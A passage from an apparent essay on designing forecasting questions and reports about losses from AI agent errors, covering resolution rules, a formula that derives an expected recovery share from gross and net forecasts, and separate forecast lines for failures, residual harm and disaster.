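3. Falls in share prices don't count. Losses on actual trades count only after subtracting the other side's gains.
4. Deleted data counts at the cost of recreating it. The cost of restoring anything counts in both versions, and nobody subtracts it later.
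5. Only what the owner has received back counts as recovered. Any disputed amount counts as lost.
6. Three named judges who have not bet on either question decide by 30 June 2032. If the amount is unclear, they choose whichever side of $1 billion is more likely.

Any event that meets the net version of a question also meets the gross version, so the net version should never have the higher probability. If it does, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. Related questions that few people trade sometimes have this kind of error. In one Manifold series on AI disasters, the price was 56% for at least 10,000 deaths and 55% for at least 1,000.

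Suppose the forecasts are 78% and 26%. Subtracting one from the other gives 52%, which is the chance that at least one billion-dollar event happens and that people recover from every one of them. To find the share of events that forecasters expect people to recover from, convert each probability back into a number of events first:

Expected share recovered = 1 − ln(1 − net probability) / ln(1 − gross probability)

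Here that is 1 − 0.30/1.51, or 80%. Dividing 26% by 78% directly would suggest only 67%.

Having both the gross and net forecasts is more useful when they change. If the net forecast rises from 26% to 37%, AI errors could be becoming more common or recovery could be getting harder. If the gross forecast has risen from 78% to 90% at the same time, the formula still gives an expected share recovered of 80%. Forecasters then expect more errors and the same success in undoing them, so better backups are not the obvious response. If the gross forecast has stayed at 78%, the expected share recovered has fallen to about 69%, and backups are the first place to look.

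The draft leaves out deaths, which need a separate question. An "or 100 lives" clause would add the same events to both versions, so the formula would understate recovery. If deadly events occurred at a rate of 0.1 a year in addition to the others, the forecasts would be 86% and 55%, and the formula would give 60% instead of 80%.

The formula also assumes that forecasters expect independent events at a steady rate. If they are unsure whether the rate is high or low, as many will be, the result is only approximate. Asking for the expected number of events in each version would avoid the conversion, but a number is harder to bet on than a Yes or No.

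### Separate lines for failures, harm and disaster

A forecast for a manager or regulator should have one line for how often the system will fail, one for the harm that will remain and one for the chance of a disaster. Using only the example log, and assuming another million tasks with the same agent and safeguards, the company's forecast for next year would be:

| Line | Forecast | Uncertainty |
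|---|---|---|
| Failures: harmful actions that take effect, including those that staff undo | 50 | about 30 to 70 |
| Harm: residual harm, including restoration costs | $1.03 million | $530,000 with no total loss, $1.53 million with two |
| Disaster: at least one total loss | 63% | 3% to over 99% |

The range for failures is wider than the earlier range of 37 to 66 for the underlying rate, because next year's count will also vary by chance. It would be even wider if many failures shared one cause.

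The middle line depends on the last one, because nearly half of the $1.03 million comes from a single total loss. If the expected number of total losses is one, the chance is about 37% for none, 37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more, so most years would have either much less harm than the average or much more. The last line is almost useless by itself because its range is so wide. The company should say so and narrow the range with other evidence, such as tests of its backups.

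A single figure for expected damage would hide all of this. On Carlini's question, for example, traders gave 64% to the lowest band of damage, under 100 deaths or $100 million, and 5% to the highest, which starts at 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. Manifold calculated an average of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. At least 96% of that average comes from the top band, which has no upper limit, so it depends mainly on how large a disaster the site assumed there. A reader couldn't tell from the average that traders thought the damage would probably be small.

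The 2025 incidents market comes closer to the right format, with separate prices for deadly incidents, for "serious" ones that cause death, serious injury or over $100,000 of damage, and for security incidents such as the deletion of important data. It excludes flaws fixed before they did damage, so it has no category for near misses. An operator could add one that counts blocked actions, because operators have the logs that outside traders lack.

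Each line should name its rule for recoveries and its exposure. The company should also score the lines separately. It will know within a year whether 50 was a good forecast of failures, but it can't tell from one year whether 63% was right for the disaster. To check that, it would have to pool its forecasts with those of other companies that define a total loss the same way.
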